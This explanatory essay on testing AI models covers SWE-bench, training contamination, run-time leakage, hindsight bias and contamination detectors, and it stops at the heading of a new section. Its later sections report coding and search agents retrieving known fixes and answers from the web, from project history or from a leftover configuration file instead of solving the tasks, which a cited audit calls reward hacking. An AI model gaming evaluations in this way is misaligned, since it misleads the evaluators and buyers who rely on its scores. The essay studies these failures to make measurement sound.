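# Testing AI models on finished work and during live work: contamination, hindsight and tailored evaluation

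## Finished work and unfinished work as test material

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to track progress, companies quote them when they launch a model, and buyers use them to guess how well a model will do a job. Many of the tasks are artificial, such as exam questions, puzzles and invented conversations. Testers who want tasks closer to professional work can make them from work that somebody has already finished, such as a bug fix that a software project accepted, a court judgment or a published news story. A *post-hoc benchmark* is a set of tasks made from finished work and scored with the help of the known result.

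The alternative is to test on unfinished work. In a *prospective test*, the answer does not yet exist, or is not yet public, when the model responds. *In-situ evaluation* means testing a model within real work as it happens.

Finished work is plentiful and inexpensive, a tester can run any number of models on it, and the known result makes scoring easy. But the model may have seen that result, and the people who wrote the test certainly knew it. Live work avoids much of this trouble, but it is slow, yields few cases and has its own biases. Nobody can repeat a live case under the same conditions.

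Few AI tests still use complete real-world tasks, whether drawn from finished or unfinished work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% relied at least partly on constructed ones. Critics say that benchmarks without real-world tasks lack ecological validity, the degree to which a test resembles the way people actually use a model. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), Li, Hagar and colleagues describe tests scraped from public records of real work as promising because they cost little to build. But they caution that the makers of these tests do not ask users whether the tasks resemble their jobs, and that some professions have no public records to scrape.

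### From finished product to test item

To turn a court judgment into a test, for example, the tester chooses a decided case and rebuilds the *starting snapshot*, the state of files and information before the work began. This snapshot contains only the pleadings, the evidence and the law in force on that date. The tester withholds the ruling and any appeal or press report that reveals it. The model gets the snapshot and an instruction, such as to decide the case and give reasons. The tester then scores the output against the *reference answer*, which is either the human product itself or a set of tests derived from it.

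Software suits this procedure better than law does, because programmers record every change and a computer can do the scoring. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, one of the most popular post-hoc benchmarks, from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A GitHub user reports a bug or requests a feature in an *issue*. To resolve it, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a bundle of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The team collected 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should).

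Every pull request records the exact version of the code it builds on, so the snapshot is easy to restore, but running old code also requires old libraries and the right version of Python. The team set up these environments by hand, one for each release of each project, and kept its own copies of the projects in case somebody later rewrote the originals' history.

A script splits the pull request into two parts, both hidden from the model. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the hidden tests, and all other changes become the human fix, or "gold patch". The model gets the old code and the text of the issue, along with only those comments posted before the programmer saved a first change, because later comments could give the solution away.

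The team then ran the tests on the old code, applied the human fix and ran them again. They kept an item only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. These *fail-to-pass* tests show whether a solution fixes the bug, while *pass-to-pass* tests, which succeed both times, show whether it has broken something else. The team also removed items whose tests call a function that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 items. The median item has a 140-word description and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files, and its human fix changes about 15 lines.

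One of these items comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that writing `sharey=1` to make two plots share a vertical axis produced an error, which said that 1 was not a valid value and that the supported values were "all", "row", "col" and "none". The user expected 1 and 0 to work like True and False. A model taking the test receives this report and the matplotlib code from before the fix.

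The old code converted a value only if it was literally True or False. The human programmer changed the check to treat anything other than text as true or false, deleted an old warning about whole numbers, and extended the list of accepted values. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of 2023, made a narrower repair that kept the old check and added exceptions for 1 and 0. There are 40 hidden tests, one fail-to-pass and 39 pass-to-pass, and failing any of them means a score of zero. Claude 2's patch passed them all, so the item counts as solved although the code differs from the human's.

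In the setting that Jimenez and colleagues call "oracle", the model receives the files that the human fix edited, which an engineer starting on the bug might not know. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of all items in this setting and 1.96% when an ordinary text search picked the files. The researchers gave this help openly, for analysis, but it shows how a detail of the known result can enter a task and raise the score. Models have improved a great deal since then. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with custom software around it, on a later selection of 500 items.

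The SWE-bench Verified selection exists partly because some hidden tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened the items for such faults. Not all the screened items run on every system. In its own runs, the research organisation Epoch AI uses the 484 items that it has validated on its infrastructure, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

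Once the procedure exists, repeating it costs little. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated version that produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 code repositories. No live study of people at work produces nearly as many cases for the same money.

### Timing and setting

The phrase "in situ" conflates timing with setting. Timing is whether the answer already exists when the model responds. Setting is whether the model is working in a real job, with real people who supply information and act on its output. The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

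| | The answer already exists | The answer does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside real work** | A public coding benchmark, such as SWE-bench | A forecasting tournament |
| **In real work, or on its records** | A replay of logged sessions | A randomised trial at a workplace |

In a forecasting tournament, models assign probabilities to events in the coming weeks or months, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The models cannot have memorised the outcomes, because the events have not happened yet. But the organisers choose the questions, and no colleague or client has to use the answers, so a newsroom that wants help extracting facts from documents learns little from the ranking.

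A *replay*, by contrast, runs a new model on logged tasks or conversations from real use. The requests are authentic, but the session is over, so the user cannot answer a follow-up question. If the new model responds differently at the second step, the rest of the log no longer fits. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design. It took queries from public usage data, sorted them by type of work activity and had a language model judge the new responses. It could build 143 benchmarks of 50 queries each from this data, one per activity, which covered only about 7% of the activities in its scheme. It had to use synthetic queries to sample the other 93%. Logs cover only work for which people already use models and whose records somebody has released.

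Of the four designs, only the randomised trial is in-situ evaluation in the full sense. The experimenter randomly assigns people or cases to a group that uses the model or one that doesn't, then compares the results. The model responds before the outcome is settled, and people act on its output. The trial is also the slowest design and the hardest to repeat, since the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

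A tester therefore has to know whether the problem is a model that already has the answer, which an open outcome guards against, or a task that is tidier than the job, which a real setting guards against. Brand and Denain see the second problem in the screened SWE-bench items, where the issue is clear and the solution well defined.

### What the model knows and what the testers know

*Training contamination* means that a model's training data contains test tasks, their answers or close variants. A model trained on GitHub, for example, may have the matplotlib fix in its training data and later be tested on the matplotlib bug. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated on SWE-bench's tasks.

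*Run-time leakage* occurs when the model gets the known answer from its tools or environment during the test. A coding model with a web browser could open the project's page and copy the merged fix, even if the fix was not in its training data.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. A tester who has read the human fix may think a vague issue is clear, or mark down a sensible attempt for missing something that only the fix revealed.

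Keeping the answer from the model prevents training contamination and run-time leakage, but it doesn't remove hindsight bias, which comes from what the test's makers and judges know. A tester can choose a bug that programmers fixed after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data supposedly ends. Jimenez and colleagues designed their procedure to allow for adding newer bugs. The tester can also cut the internet connection. The model then doesn't know the fix, but the tester still knew it when choosing the bug and approving the wording of the test item.

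Contamination normally makes a model's score too high because the model already has the answer, while hindsight can make the score too high or too low. A test becomes too easy if its makers leave out cases that never reached a clean result, and too hard if they expect answers that became obvious only once the outcome was known.

### A large biased test against a small clean one

Suppose that a model would succeed on a share *p* of all the tasks a tester cares about, and that the tester tries it on *n* tasks. The score can miss *p* because the test leans one way, by an amount *b*, and because a limited sample varies by luck. Write the score as *p* + *b* + *e*, where *e* is the luck, with an average of zero. The squared miss is then *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term averages out to nothing, and the average of *e*² is the variance of the score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails,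 this gives

mean squared error ≈ *b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the second term by treating the tasks as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. (The formula is approximate because, strictly speaking, the luck depends on the biased success rate, *p* + *b*, which changes little in the cases below.) The square root of the whole expression is the typical error, in the same units as the score.

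If a model's true success rate is 60%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24. A benchmark of 500 tasks with a bias of 10 points then has a mean squared error of 0.10² + 0.24/500 ≈ 0.0105, and its typical error, the square root, is about 10 points. Thirty tasks without bias have a mean squared error of 0.24/30 = 0.008 and a typical error of about 9 points. The small test is slightly more accurate, and would be even if the benchmark had a million tasks, because the bias would still produce a typical error of 10 points.

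The comparison turns on the size of the bias, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Bias of the 500-task benchmark | Its typical error | Unbiased tasks needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.2 points | 500 |
| 2 points | 3.0 points | 273 |
| 5 points | 5.5 points | 81 |
| 10 points | 10.2 points | 23 |

The right-hand column shows the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the biased one. *Missing data as data*, an article on crowdsourced health data, calls this the effective sample size. Survey researchers have seen large gaps of this kind. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of Covid vaccination in India in 2021 with figures from an official portal. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and a more carefully designed one with 2,700 respondents was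 off by 14%.

For AI tests, then, a post-hoc benchmark with a bias of 2 points is more accurate than almost any live study an ordinary organisation could afford, but one with a bias of 10 points is less accurate than a month of careful live trials. The thirty clean tasks are an idealisation, since live tests have biases too.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. By Brand and Denain's count, nearly half of the 500 screened SWE-bench items come from a single project, the web framework Django, so a model that knows Django well gains on all of them. Miller shows that allowing for such clusters can triple the standard error, as it did on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Thirty live cases from one office would have the same problem. A live case also happens only once, whereas a tester can run the model repeatedly on each finished task and average the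 results, which removes some of the luck. In an example of Miller's where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, four runs per task halve the variance.

A tester can estimate the sampling error from the scores alone, although only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Detecting the bias requires evidence beyond those scores, such as results on a second set of tasks that the model cannot have seen.

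Bias matters less when the question is only which of two models is better. If it raises both scores by 10 points, the difference between them is still correct. Miller recommends comparing models task by task, which also reduces noise because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Equal gains are doubtful with contamination, though, because models with different training data and cutoffs may have been trained on different shares of the benchmark.

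## When the finished work was in the training data

A model's training data can include a published bug fix even if it doesn't include the benchmark built from it. Developers of coding models usually train on recent copies of public repositories, which contain old fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. The Stack v2 contained over 85% of the repositories behind the benchmarks, and more than half of the fixes were still in place in those repositories. Training on such copies exposes a model to the corrected code even if the pull request is missing.

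Text about the work can also give away the answer. Release notes, for example, list what changed in each version. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also point to blog posts, teaching materials, solution write-ups, the benchmark's own files, and the question-and-answer sets that developers use for later training. Some developers may include test items in the training data on purpose to raise their scores. Training data can also contain test items in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for these reworded duplicates and found them for 78% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces.

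Keeping a test secret blocks few of these routes. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish training data that contains the test item from data that contains the source document, the later outcome or the general pattern of the task. A secret test guards only against exposure to the item. Their example is a private clinical-genomics benchmark built from published case reports, which is contaminated from the day it is made because the reports are already online. Anyone who makes a test from published work has this problem. (Exposure to later outcomes matters most in forecasting.)

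### How recall changes a ranking

Suppose that a model recalls the answers to a share *c* of the tasks and gets all of those right, and that it solves the rest at its true success rate *p*. Then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

A model that can solve 50% of tasks without having seen the answers, but recalls the answers to 30% of the tasks in a test, scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. It ranks above a model that can solve 60% and recalls none, so a buyer who trusts the ranking picks the worse model.

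Subtracting *p* from the score gives the inflation, *c*(1 − *p*). Recall raises a weak model's score more, because the model would otherwise have failed more of the recalled tasks. Recalling 30% of the tasks adds 15 points to a model with a true rate of 50%, but only 3 points to one at 90%. A model with true rate *p* overtakes a better one with rate *q* once *c* exceeds (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which is 20% in the earlier example. This threshold is much lower when the two true rates are close. The top two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that Wu and colleagues studied in October 2025 scored 78.8% and 76.8%. If those were true rates, the lower model could overtake the higher one by recalling 9% of the tasks.

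The formula assumes that the recalled tasks are as hard as the others. If a model mostly recalls easy fixes that it could have written anyway, the inflation is smaller. The formula also applies only to tasks that the model recalls, which may be a small part of what was in its training data.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this difference by controlling which answers the models saw in training. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and a correct answer that nobody could work out from the task. For each of two models and two kinds of task, Singh trained a pair of adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. The two adapters trained on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so for every task, one had seen the answer and the other had not. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate for guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and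 10.7 points.

Solving the recall formula for *c* gives (score − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which is between 4% and 14% in Singh's experiment, even though the adapters had trained on every answer 64 times. Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength, so these percentages do not carry over to commercial models. They still show that the share of tasks a model has seen can be far larger than the share that raises its score.

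### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had begun to suspect contamination when its own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained the parameter's name, an estimate that it was added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and a note that the code it was working on might be older.

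OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 question three others: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and changed its approach after each reply. One judge model graded how much new, task-specific information the replies contained. In the cases graded as strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

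All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some items. GPT-5.2 was given a task's number and part of its description, and it wrote the exact check that the human programmer had added to Django's login code, including a condition on the password that the description does not mention. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task number to reproduce a change to Django's rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. This is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned those lines from a copy of the code made before the fix.

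OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks were affected or how many points contamination added to any score. If recall explained all 31 near-impossible solutions, it would account for 6.2 points. OpenAI does not say that it did, and recall may have helped on ordinary tasks too. Unlike in the probe, a model taking the benchmark gets no coaching from a questioner who knows the answer. When OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

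### Estimates of the number of tasks and points

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted the SWE-bench Verified tasks on which models showed evidence of recall. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and checked its replies for details they had not yet disclosed. Every model tested showed evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled details of the fix or of the hidden tests. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which is possible without having seen the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the correct file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but also for up to 53% of tasks from outside the benchmark.

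Wu and colleagues estimated how many points a model gained from tasks it had probably seen by removing those tasks and scoring it on the rest. Their method first tests whether the model trained on a project by giving it the start of code snippets that recur in that project and checking whether it continues them with words that are rare elsewhere. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's knowledge cutoff. For most of the leading entries, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the tenth entry's fell from 70.4% to 62.1%.

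Part of that fall comes from the remaining tasks being harder, not from memory. Tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours make up 8% of the full set but 14% of the remainder. Reweighting the results to the original mix of difficulty shrinks the top entry's drop from 4.1 points to about 1.2, and the tenth's from 8.3 to about 5.3. However, the "clean" tasks may still be contaminated, since a model can learn of a fix from release notes or an older copy of the code.

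Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models, which they attribute to better generalisation. Under the recall formula, the drop would shrink even if newer models recalled just as many tasks, because better models have less to gain from recall.

Anthropic screens its models' solutions for signs of memorisation. According to public notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Claude model compares each solution with the human fix and estimates the probability that the solution came from memory. Problems rated 0.7 or higher for any of the compared models make up 8–15% of the SWE-bench problems, and removing them narrows Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Outsiders often cannot repeat such a check. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticises Anthropic for announcing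 a score of 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 without saying which problems its screen had flagged.

Comparing a model's solution with the human fix can also suggest memorization where there was none or miss it where it occurred, as Wu and colleagues point out. A capable model may arrive at the human fix from the issue alone, while a model that remembers the idea of a fix may write it differently.

### Text overlap and canary strings

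The simplest detection method is to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so outsiders search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained both the correct answer and over 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. They then hid a word or a wrong answer option in the same questions and asked six models to restore it. This flagged 72.5% of the questions on average.

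Neither figure is the share of questions that the models had seen. A web search covers only part of the training data, and the paper's chance baseline does not account for a language model's ability to guess many missing words from context. Overlap searches also miss paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrased test items evaded overlap filters, yet training on them raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

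Some benchmark makers put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can remove them before training. This works only if everyone who copies the test includes the string and every developer filters for it. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that several models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, an early collection of tasks. This proves that the models were trained on some document containing the string, but not that they were trained on the test, because blog posts about evaluation also contain it. Adding a string to a benchmark also doesn't mark the original bug report or fix, which programmers published years earlier.

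### Statistical tests on a model's predictions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Several detectors look for traces of training in these probabilities. One compares the probability of a whole benchmark file in its published order with its probability in many random orders. If the items are in arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. The tester suspects contamination if the published order is more probable than nearly all the shuffled ones.

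Singh notes that tests of this kind give an exact guarantee on the false alarm rate. But the guarantee holds only if the items are in arbitrary order, not sorted by date or difficulty. The method also misses items that entered the training data separately, as old GitHub fixes do. And it needs the model's probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026).

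Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three other detectors on 25 models, mostly ones whose training data is known. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Each detector failed when its main assumption did:

- *LLM Dataset Inference* asks whether the model finds the suspect items more familiar than similar items it has never seen. The two sets must be alike in every other way. For the open model OLMo 2, the detector wrongly flagged the training portions of MMLU and of a reading test, probably because they differ in style or difficulty from the test portions that served as the comparison.
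- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* has a language model write the comparison set. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, the imitations were easy to tell from real text, and 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With nearly the full data, 23 were.
- *CoDeC* places another item from the same dataset before the one under test. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text but can interfere with text that it has memorised. The scores were nearly the same for items the model had trained on and for similar items it had not, so the method detects familiarity with a type of text and cannot confirm exposure to a particular test.

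Lau and colleagues adapted CoDeC's idea for models that return only text by counting how often the extra context makes a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. On 11 open models, a dataset the model had trained on scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. The method failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Across all five commercial models, MMLU, which has been public for years, looked no more familiar than texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues explain that a strong model predicts well-known text correctly with or without context, so few predictions change. A negative result on a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the test was absent from its training data.

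A clean result also expires. As *EvalSafetyGap (2026)* warns, the next crawl of the web may pick up a benchmark that is clean today.

### Scores before and after the knowledge cutoff

A tester who can't see a model's probabilities can compare its scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. This comparison assumes that the developer states the cutoff correctly and that the two groups of tasks are equally hard. The second assumption is often false. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks from *SWE-rebench* that were newer than the model. The gap of almost 30 points combines the effects of contamination with those of differences in projects, task selection and difficulty.

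*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues? (2025)* cites several papers that describe the effect of contamination on SWE-bench as limited. One of them, the original SWE-bench paper, found no correlation between a task's date and its difficulty. This was weak evidence even in 2023, because the best model solved under 5% of the tasks, which left little room for scores to differ by date. The finding also doesn't cover later models with more training data and higher scores.

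One remedy is to also test an older model whose training cutoff precedes both groups of tasks. If that model also does worse on the newer tasks, they are probably harder.

### Retro-holdouts

A *retro-holdout* is a newly written twin of a public test. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, made one for part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They drew original questions at random and wrote a new one modelled on each, without help from a language model. Then they used four checks to see whether anything distinguished the twin from the original:

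- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to find both sets equally hard.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.
- The questions in the new set had to resemble one another in meaning about as much as those in the original.

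The twin passed all four checks. The researchers then gave both sets to twenty models, some of which scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the open model Mistral 7B. An earlier study had tested how often these three models could restore a hidden TruthfulQA answer option word for word. Mistral did so most often and GPT-3.5 least often, the reverse of their order by score gap. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support using verbatim recall to estimate how much a score is inflated.

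Of the methods here, a retro-holdout comes closest to measuring the number missing from OpenAI's probe. But passing the checks does not prove that the sets are equally hard, and for one of the older models the margin of error on difficulty was 8 points, about the size of Mistral's gap. The twin is also valid only for models trained before January 2024, when parts of it appeared online. Anyone can write another question about a misconception, but a twin of a real bug fix would need another real bug that is equally hard, comes from a similar project and is absent from every model's training data.

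Other researchers leave the test unchanged and try to suppress memorised answers while the model responds. They usually judge success by whether the model's average score falls to that of a clean model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. If suppression leaves scores on half the questions 20 points too high and pushes scores on the other half 20 points too low, the average matches the clean model's even though the score on every question is wrong.

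### Expertise or contamination

Prior knowledge can be a legitimate part of a model's ability. An engineer who has worked on Django for ten years knows where things are and how they fit together, and employers pay for that knowledge. If a model has learned the same things from its training data, subtracting that knowledge from its score would understate the model's value.

Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure. For software, a practical way to apply this criterion is to ask whether the knowledge would also help with the next bug in the same project. Knowing which file handles logins would help, but knowing the exact lines that fixed a particular bug usually would not.

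Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by disguising the code. They renamed files, functions and classes throughout each project, reordered definitions, rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour, and reworded the issue. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue alone lowered scores by at most 2 points. Singh's results also suggest that rewording is a poor remedy, since exposure still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points after a paraphrase.

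To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. They conclude that the drop on SWE-bench Verified comes from lost familiarity with the tasks. That is plausible, but they checked only one model, and it solved few of the newer tasks.

But lost familiarity is not necessarily contamination, because an expert on Django would also struggle if somebody renamed everything in it. On one disguised Django task, the model took 217 steps instead of 37 but reached the same fix. It had lost its knowledge of the project's layout, which counts as expertise by the criterion above. The newer tasks can't separate lost expertise from contamination if they come from less famous projects, where the model had less expertise to lose. A better comparison would disguise both new and old Django bugs. A larger drop on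 the old bugs would point to contamination, because the drop on the new ones would measure lost expertise.

The criterion fails when the same fact is both useful knowledge and the answer. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` meets the criterion because knowing that the parameter exists helps anyone who writes software with Django 4.1. But on a task set just before the parameter existed, that knowledge also supplies the name that the hidden tests require. Leading court judgments raise the same problem. A competent lawyer must know them for every later dispute on the point, but a model asked to decide the original case from its pleadings can use that knowledge to repeat the ruling.

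## When the model looks up the answer or recognises the test

Run-time leakage is a risk for agents, the term developers use for models that use tools. An agent runs a search or a command, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats. Any page or file it can access may reveal the answer.

Choosing tasks from after the knowledge cutoff does not stop a model from looking up the answer. A bug that programmers fixed last week is too recent for the training data, but the fix is already on GitHub. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed this out in 2025 after searching its own test logs for cheating. Agents can find some of the leaks it describes without internet access. In one set of hacking challenges, somebody had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file, and agents found it.

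### Copies of the test on the web

*Search-time contamination* occurs when an agent's search returns material from the test itself, such as a question with its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured it by giving three Perplexity search agents questions from Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They logged every source and flagged a question if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.1% in SimpleQA and 2–4% in GPQA.

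On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. The researchers therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, however, agents did no better on questions where they found a copy than on the others. Turning search off also barely changed overall scores, so the models could probably answer most of the questions unaided.

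If the fall was 15 percentage points, copying from Hugging Face added about half a point to the score on Humanity's Last Exam (3.4% of 15). That would rarely change a ranking, since Han and colleagues report a gap of 2.2 points between OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini. But the check covered only Hugging Face pages with the benchmark's name in the address, so it missed blogs, papers and other copies. Scores on two of the benchmarks also fell when the agents could search only pages from before the benchmark's release. This suggests that other later pages helped too, although such date filters are unreliable.

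In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and had a judge model decide whether each page the agent opened gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages that gave away the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it read such a page and 79% just after. The true jump is smaller, because steps without a provisional answer counted as wrong. Finding a site that merely looked related to the benchmark did not reliably help, and on two of the six benchmarks the agent did worse on questions where this happened.

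The paper reports a maximum inflation of 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. However, the judge found leaked answers for only three of those questions, so copying those answers could have added at most 2 points.

Even frequent leakage may barely raise a strong model's score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The formula for recalled answers, score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, also applies to looked-up answers. With *c* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.97, it gives about 99%.

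The leakage rate also depends on where an agent searches. Wang and colleagues found no leaks on MedQA for Valyu, an agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. On a benchmark made from PubMed articles, Valyu's leakage rate was 78%.

### Cursor's audit of coding agents

Coding agents can also find the answer in the files they are given. A coding task comes with a copy of the project, which often includes a record of every change. If the testers restore the old code but leave the later changes in the record, the agent receives the fix along with the bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls this leak "structural" because it affects any benchmark that supplies the project's full history.

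Looking up the answer seemed rare in 2025. CAISI estimated that at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified runs had succeeded by looking at newer code. It caught only o3 doing so, on two of 498 tasks.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, reported a far higher rate in July 2026. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes the company's use of a model to audit 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the solution passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it searched the project's history for the fix.

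Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of the software libraries a project needs. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

The 63% figure greatly overstates how much of Opus 4.8's score depended on copying. It amounts to 55% of all tasks, so if the model had been unable to solve any of those unaided, its closed score would have been about 32%, not 73.0%. With *c* at 55% and *p* at the closed score of 73.0%, the formula gives an open score of 88%, close to the actual 87.1%. This is consistent with the model looking up fixes about as often for bugs it could have solved unaided as for bugs it couldn't.

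Composer lost more points partly because copying could raise its score by more. Solving the formula for *c* gives 45% for Composer and 52% for Opus 4.8, so Composer may have copied less often despite its larger drop.

These drops can reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 Max by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 points without it. Cursor has a commercial reason to discredit public benchmarks, since it promotes CursorBench, its own test built from non-public code. But Cursor's own product had the largest gap in the audit, which makes the finding more credible.

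The gaps depend on the set-up and the model. Agents tried to find the fix more often when their instructions told them to work without stopping, and OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps than the newest Claude models. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) independently tested the effect and avoided the last problem by removing only the later history. None of the eight models it ran on the 300 Multilingual tasks scored higher without that history. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.7 lost at most 5.1 points on the same benchmark, even though Cursor also blocked the internet. The size of the effect therefore varies with the software around the model, but the leak raised scores in both tests. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), others have documented similar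 leaks in Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two more tests for agents.

OpenAI's probe had found less training contamination on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark can thus be fairly free of training contamination and still leak answers badly during the test.

### When looking things up is part of the job

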